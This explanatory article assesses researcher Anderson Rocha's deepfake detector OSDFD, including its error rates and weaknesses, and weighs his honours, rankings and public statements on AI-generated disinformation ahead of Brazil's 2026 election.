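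The network itself is a large, general-purpose one that other researchers had already trained on ordinary pictures. Kong and colleagues leave it unchanged and train only small added modules. One type subtracts the value at the centre of each small patch from the values around it:

output = Σ weight × (neighbour − centre)

Every difference is zero on a perfectly even patch, so the output is zero, but the differences are large at a seam where someone has pasted in a face. The better of the two versions uses CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, and trains 2.9 million parameters (adjustable numbers) instead of CLIP's 303 million.

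The authors trained the detector on FaceForensics++, a standard collection with 1,000 genuine videos and 1,000 forgeries made by each of four methods, and tested it on six other collections. Acácio reports a 90% success rate on unfamiliar data, which matches the CLIP version's average area under the curve of 90.17%. Like the 98.2% in the retinopathy study, that figure measures how well the program ranks cases, not how often it classifies them correctly.

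The paper's equal error rate is more informative for someone deciding whether to trust a video. This is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of fakes the detector misses equals the percentage of genuine videos it wrongly flags. It averaged 16.7%, ranging from 1.5% on the easiest collection to 27.5% on the hardest. If 20 of every 1,000 videos people check were fake, the detector would, at the average rate, catch about 17 of them but also flag about 164 genuine ones, so fewer than one warning in ten would be correct. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more fakes.

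OSDFD does well against other detectors, but its lead over the best of them is small. A 2025 detector that also uses CLIP averaged 89.55% on the same six collections and beat OSDFD on three of them. One result for OSDFD's smaller version also looks high. In the main comparison, it scored 83.4% on single frames from a collection of celebrity deepfakes, but it averaged 79.6% when the researchers repeated the training with seven different random starting points.

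Compression is a serious weakness. In one set of tests, the CLIP version was trained on three forgery methods and tested on the fourth, and it correctly classified 82% of lightly compressed images but only 70% of heavily compressed ones. It also has trouble with fakes that change a person's expression instead of replacing the face. Because it judges each frame separately, it cannot use unnatural movement as a clue. The authors also report that it performs worse under the most severe blur and noise, and that such detectors may work less well for some demographic groups.

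These weaknesses matter for Rocha's plans. He told Acácio that he wants the detector to run on phones and to work as a WhatsApp filter that users could ask to check a suspicious video. Videos on messaging services are often heavily compressed. The detector's size is also a problem. It takes little computation to update because few of its parameters are trained, but every check still has to run all of CLIP. Rocha expected to halve the remaining 10% within six months to a year. The group's first WhatsApp filter will deal with scams, such as fake romances and urgent requests for money from a supposed relative. Since March 2026, a student on a Horus scholarship has been assembling examples of phishing messages, according to FAPESP's *Data collection and baselines implementation for phishing detection*.

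Another of Rocha's detectors may be a better starting point for phones. *VideoFakeD*, by Bastos, Rocha and Schwartz, combines traditional measurements of texture and light with a network of at most 1.6 million parameters that also checks for inconsistencies between frames. It classified 96.7% of the FaceForensics++ collection correctly, but OSDFD was trained on that collection, so the score is not comparable with OSDFD's results on unfamiliar fakes.

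## What do his honours certify, and what does he say in public about AI?

Rocha won his first major international award in July 2011, two years after joining the faculty and well before his group began working on deepfakes. His profiles now list many more distinctions, including research prizes, project grants, elected offices and places in rankings, which are evidence of quite different things.

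### The Microsoft fellowship

The 2011 award was a Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship for early-career academics. Universities nominated the candidates, according to *Microsoft Research Announces 2011 Faculty Fellows* (Gianchandani, 2011). Microsoft Research (2011) reported that more than 100 expert reviewers took part in the selection, and that a panel of Microsoft executives, Microsoft researchers and professors from leading US universities interviewed the 18 finalists in person. Rocha was one of eight who became fellows. The other seven worked in the United States, Austria and Australia, and included Jure Leskovec of Stanford and Noah Snavely of Cornell.

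Each fellow received an unrestricted gift of up to US$200,000, which they could spend on students, equipment or a change of research plans. Microsoft put the programme's budget at US$1.4 million a year. Eight full grants would have cost US$1.6 million, so some fellows may have received less than the maximum.

The reviewers were looking for future academic leaders, and considered leadership and the ability to explain complex ideas as well as research. The fellowship shows that a demanding panel expected a great deal of Rocha. It came two years before his best-known theoretical paper, on open set recognition, so it was not a judgement of that work. His proposals at the time were mainly about police work. Gianchandani described plans to help investigators organise and classify digital evidence, trace its source and expose tampering.

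Rocha told Microsoft that, as far as he had been told, he was the "first Latin American researcher actually working in Latin America" to win the fellowship. Microsoft printed the remark without confirming it. The claim is plausible, since the programme had named only 40 fellows in seven years, but it doesn't rule out earlier Latin American winners who worked elsewhere. Rocha hoped the award would encourage other young researchers in the region.

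### IEEE Fellow

IEEE is an international association of engineers and scientists, and Fellow is its highest grade of membership. The official citation, in the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *55 SPS Members Elevated to Fellow* (2024), credits Rocha with "contributions to digital forensics using machine learning". This is more informative than "extraordinary contributions to science and research", the phrase on his own page, because it identifies the work IEEE honoured.

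Rocha is in the IEEE Fellow class of 2024, whose members hold the grade from 1 January of that year. His page and FAPESP's profile both give the year as 2023, probably because IEEE made the decision then. It normally announces each class late the previous year.

A candidate for IEEE Fellow must already be a Senior Member and must normally have belonged to IEEE for at least five years. Rocha had been a member since 2005, according to Unicamp's *Prof. Anderson Rocha Receives Recognition from IEEE*. The relevant IEEE society evaluates the candidates, and IEEE's board of directors then confers the grade on at most 0.1% of the voting members each year. Unicamp cited this limit as a sign of prestige. The limit makes the grade sound more selective than it is, because most voting members are not candidates in any given year. The candidates' success rate would be a better measure. Even so, the grade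 is the strongest evidence among his honours that specialists abroad value his forensic research.

### Chairing the forensics committee

Rocha also chairs the Information Forensics and Security Technical Committee of IEEE's Signal Processing Society. The committee's subjects include multimedia forensics, biometric security and hidden data. In *The Information Forensics and Security Technical Committee* (2020), Rocha described it as one of the society's 13 technical committees, with a mission to lead scientific and technological development in forensics and security.

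The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Information Forensics and Security Policies & Procedures* (2008), last revised in 2015, sets the committee's size at 30 to 35 voting members. The chair oversees the review of papers in the field for the society's two large conferences, on signal processing and on image processing. The chair also appoints the members of the subcommittees, including one that handles nominations for the society's awards and another that seeks proposals to host the committee's annual workshop. When journal editors ask for reviewers or new associate editors, the chair recommends them. The chair is also a voting member of the society's Technical Directions Board.

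Members elect a vice chair, who automatically becomes chair. The office therefore shows that Rocha's colleagues trust him to run the field's affairs, but not how they judge his research.

According to FAPESP, Rocha chaired the committee in 2019–2020 and again in 2025–2026. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's own pages confirm the second term. Its *Call for Papers* page names him as chair until 31 December 2026, and its *Information Forensics and Security* page lists his predecessor, Zekeriya Erkin, as chair until 31 December 2024. The evidence for the first term is weaker, but the dates fit the rules, which set a term of two calendar years and allow a second one only after a break. Rocha's article about the committee also appeared during that term, in May 2020.

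Rocha lists the chairmanship and two lectureships together on his page, under the dates 2025–2027. His term as chair ends in 2026, but he then automatically becomes past chair, normally for a year, and keeps his vote.

Doërr and Bas (2015), in *Activity Update from the IFS-TC*, thanked him among the members who had just left. Members serve three years, so this earlier term probably ran from 2012 to 2014.

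The IEEE Signal Processing Society (2025) also named him a Distinguished Lecturer in its class of 2026, for a term that runs until the end of 2027. These lecturers speak to the society's local chapters. He holds a similar post at IEEE's Biometrics Council from 2025 to 2027. His own committee handles nominations for the society's lectureship, but its 2015 rules bar it from accepting nominations of serving members. If those rules still applied, another body must have nominated him.

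### Google, Singapore and Unicamp

Rocha's Unicamp page lists seven Google Research Awards for Latin America, from 2016 to 2022, and separately describes him as a "Microsoft & Google Faculty Fellow". The seven awards are grants for particular projects. An undated list from Google names 12 Latin American recipients, each with a proposal, such as a sensor for dengue mosquitoes or a test for dementia. Rocha is not among them, but the list covers only one round.

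The Google fellowship is harder to identify. Rocha gives no date for it, and FAPESP's profile calls him a "Google Research Faculty Fellow". Google also ran a worldwide grant programme for professors, which for some years was called Faculty Research Awards. He may have won one of those grants and called it a fellowship by analogy with Microsoft's, in which case it would be separate from the seven Latin American awards but similar in kind. Such grants show that Google's reviewers thought a proposal worth funding. Seven are a good sign that they were satisfied with his work, though Google also favours research that interests it.

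In 2016 he became a fellow of the Tan Chin Tuan Foundation in Singapore. The foundation has paid for exchanges between foreign engineering academics and Nanyang Technological University, where Rocha's frequent co-author Alex Kot works. This was therefore probably a visiting fellowship, which is better evidence of an established collaboration than of a prize-winning result.

In 2025, Rocha's own university, Unicamp, gave him the Zeferino Vaz Award, named after its founder. Rocha and FAPESP both describe it as the university's most prestigious distinction for scientists. He competed only with colleagues at Unicamp, but they know his work well, and Unicamp is one of Brazil's leading research universities.

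### The Brazilian Academy of Sciences

Rocha still describes himself as an elected affiliate member of the Brazilian Academy of Sciences, but this is almost certainly out of date. The academy created the category in 2007 for talented young scientists. Full members in each region elect that region's affiliates for a non-renewable five-year term, according to the academy's *Relatório Anual de Atividades 2013*.

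Neither his page nor FAPESP's profile gives the dates of his membership. Terms last five years and usually begin in the January after the election. Academia Brasileira de Ciências' *Relatório Anual de Atividades 2012* (2013), for example, lists terms from 2012 to 2016 for affiliates from the northeast elected in 2011. Rocha could therefore be an affiliate in 2026 only if the academy had elected him in 2021 or later. That is unlikely for an early-career category, because by 2021 he had been on the faculty for twelve years and was directing his institute. He more probably served in the 2010s and is now a former affiliate.

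The distinction was significant, since the country had only 125 affiliates in 2012. The academy chose equal numbers from each region. São Paulo, which counted as its own region, produces more research than any other state, so competition for its places was probably the toughest.

Affiliates do not automatically become full members. The academy had 482 full members in 2013, and when it elected two former affiliates to full membership that December, its president called this a milestone. Rocha claims only the affiliate title. He also lists affiliate membership of the Brazilian Academy of Forensic Sciences, a separate body.

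### The "top 2%" ranking

Rocha's profiles place him among the world's top 2% of scientists, citing "Stanford/PLOS ONE" and the website Research.com. The first is a ranking by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues, who in fact published their method in a different journal, *PLOS Biology*. They use Scopus, a large commercial database of research papers, and combine six measures for each scientist:

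- total citations
- the h-index, which is the largest number h such that the scientist has h papers with at least h citations each
- a version of the h-index that divides the credit for a paper among its authors
- citations to papers the scientist wrote alone
- citations to papers as sole or first author
- citations to papers as sole, first or last author

The measures have very different sizes, so the method puts each on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them up:

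score = Σ ln(1 + value) / ln(1 + highest value of any scientist)

The logarithm keeps huge citation counts from dominating the score. If the most cited scientist had 300,000 citations, someone with 10,000 would get 0.73 for that measure, and doubling the count to 20,000 would raise that to only 0.79.

The list includes the 100,000 scientists with the highest scores, plus others in the top 2% of their own subfield, for a total of roughly 200,000 people. One version covers whole careers and another covers citations in a single year, and Rocha does not specify which he means. The difference matters because a single widely cited recent paper helps far more in the annual list.

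Three of the six measures depend on a scientist's position in the list of authors. In many fields the first author did most of the work and the last one led the group. Rocha was the second of four authors on the 2013 open set paper. Its citations count towards his total and can raise both versions of his h-index, but they add nothing to the three measures based on position, whatever he contributed to the paper.

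Citations are also weak evidence of whether a method works outside the laboratory. Researchers may cite a detector because it is the standard comparison or because they have found a flaw in it. The examination of the forged Rousseff police record was clearly important to the public, but work of that kind can earn few citations.

Research.com's ranking relies mainly on an h-index that counts only papers in the scientist's own discipline, so it shares most of these limits. Together, the two rankings support the modest conclusion that other researchers cite Rocha far more than they cite most scientists.

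His productivity fellowship from CNPq, Brazil's national research council, involves more human judgment, because a committee from each applicant's field assesses their record and plans. FAPESP's profile gives his grade as 1C, the middle of a five-step scale that runs from 2 through 1D, 1C and 1B to 1A. This solid grade is a useful check on the more flattering "2%".

### What he says about deepfakes

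Rocha also lists a place in a 2025 Forbes top ten for technology and innovation, and LinkedIn has named him a Top Voice in AI. These honours mainly reflect public visibility. He offers talks and advice in four languages to universities, companies and governments, and on his page he describes his subject as "how AI can defend truth in the age of synthetic realities".

He explained part of that idea to Acácio in an interview published on 8 July 2026, about three months before Brazil's general election. He started from the premise behind his work on open set recognition, that nobody can know in advance every way someone might falsify content. Acácio describes the detector they discussed, OSDFD, as learning what is normal in real images, such as skin texture, light and shadow.

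The strongest objection is that real images change too. Many phones now merge several exposures and use AI to sharpen faces, so a detector trained on footage from older phones may flag a genuine video from a new model as abnormal. Generators are also getting better at producing normal skin and shadows. Learning from genuine images delays the problem of unfamiliar fakes, but the detector will still need regular retraining.

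Rocha also argued that people need tools to check what they see online, to reduce fraud and disinformation. The WhatsApp filter he has in mind would warn users without making a final judgement. His group is starting with scams because there are so many on WhatsApp.

Figures from the fact-checking agency Lupa, which Acácio reports, suggest that political fakes deserve at least as much attention as financial scams. Lupa checked 39 pieces of AI-generated disinformation in 2024, of which 14 concerned scams and 13 politics. In 2025 it checked 159, of which 48 concerned scams and 71 politics. Rocha's priority may still be right, since fact-checkers seldom see the private messages in which many scams take place.

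False alarms are a serious problem for such a filter, because they would outnumber correct warnings if few of the videos were fake. Letting users choose what to check helps, because they would mostly submit videos they already doubted. If 300 of every 1,000 submitted videos were fake, OSDFD would catch about 250 of them at its average error rate and wrongly flag about 117 genuine videos, so roughly two in three warnings would be correct. It would also miss about 50 fakes, and users might take the absence of a warning as proof that a video was real.

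A filter that runs only on request also cannot help someone who doesn't doubt a video. Acácio cites a 2025 deepfake in which the footballer Paulo Henrique Ganso seemed to offer free Fluminense shirts to fans who paid for delivery. A fan who believed it would have had no reason to check. Automatic checks would reach such people but would bring back the problem of false alarms, since most videos are genuine.

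The election made the question more urgent. In May 2026 Nunes Marques, president of Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, warned that a deepfake released on the eve of the runoff could reach millions of voters before any court ruled on it. His warning supports the case for giving voters a tool they can use immediately.

Brazil's electoral rules require labels on AI-generated campaign content. *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that Lupa's VigIA project examined 920 items made with AI during the campaign and found that 554 were deepfakes. Most of the posts lacked the required label. A labelling rule depends on the people who publish the material to comply, and those who want to deceive voters have little reason to do so. A detector doesn't need their cooperation, although it makes mistakes that an honest label would not.

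Over the years, Rocha has described his research as being for a wider range of people. In 2011 he told Microsoft that he wanted to help law enforcement agencies in Brazil and abroad fight organised crime. By 2026 he was talking about a tool that anyone with a phone could use.
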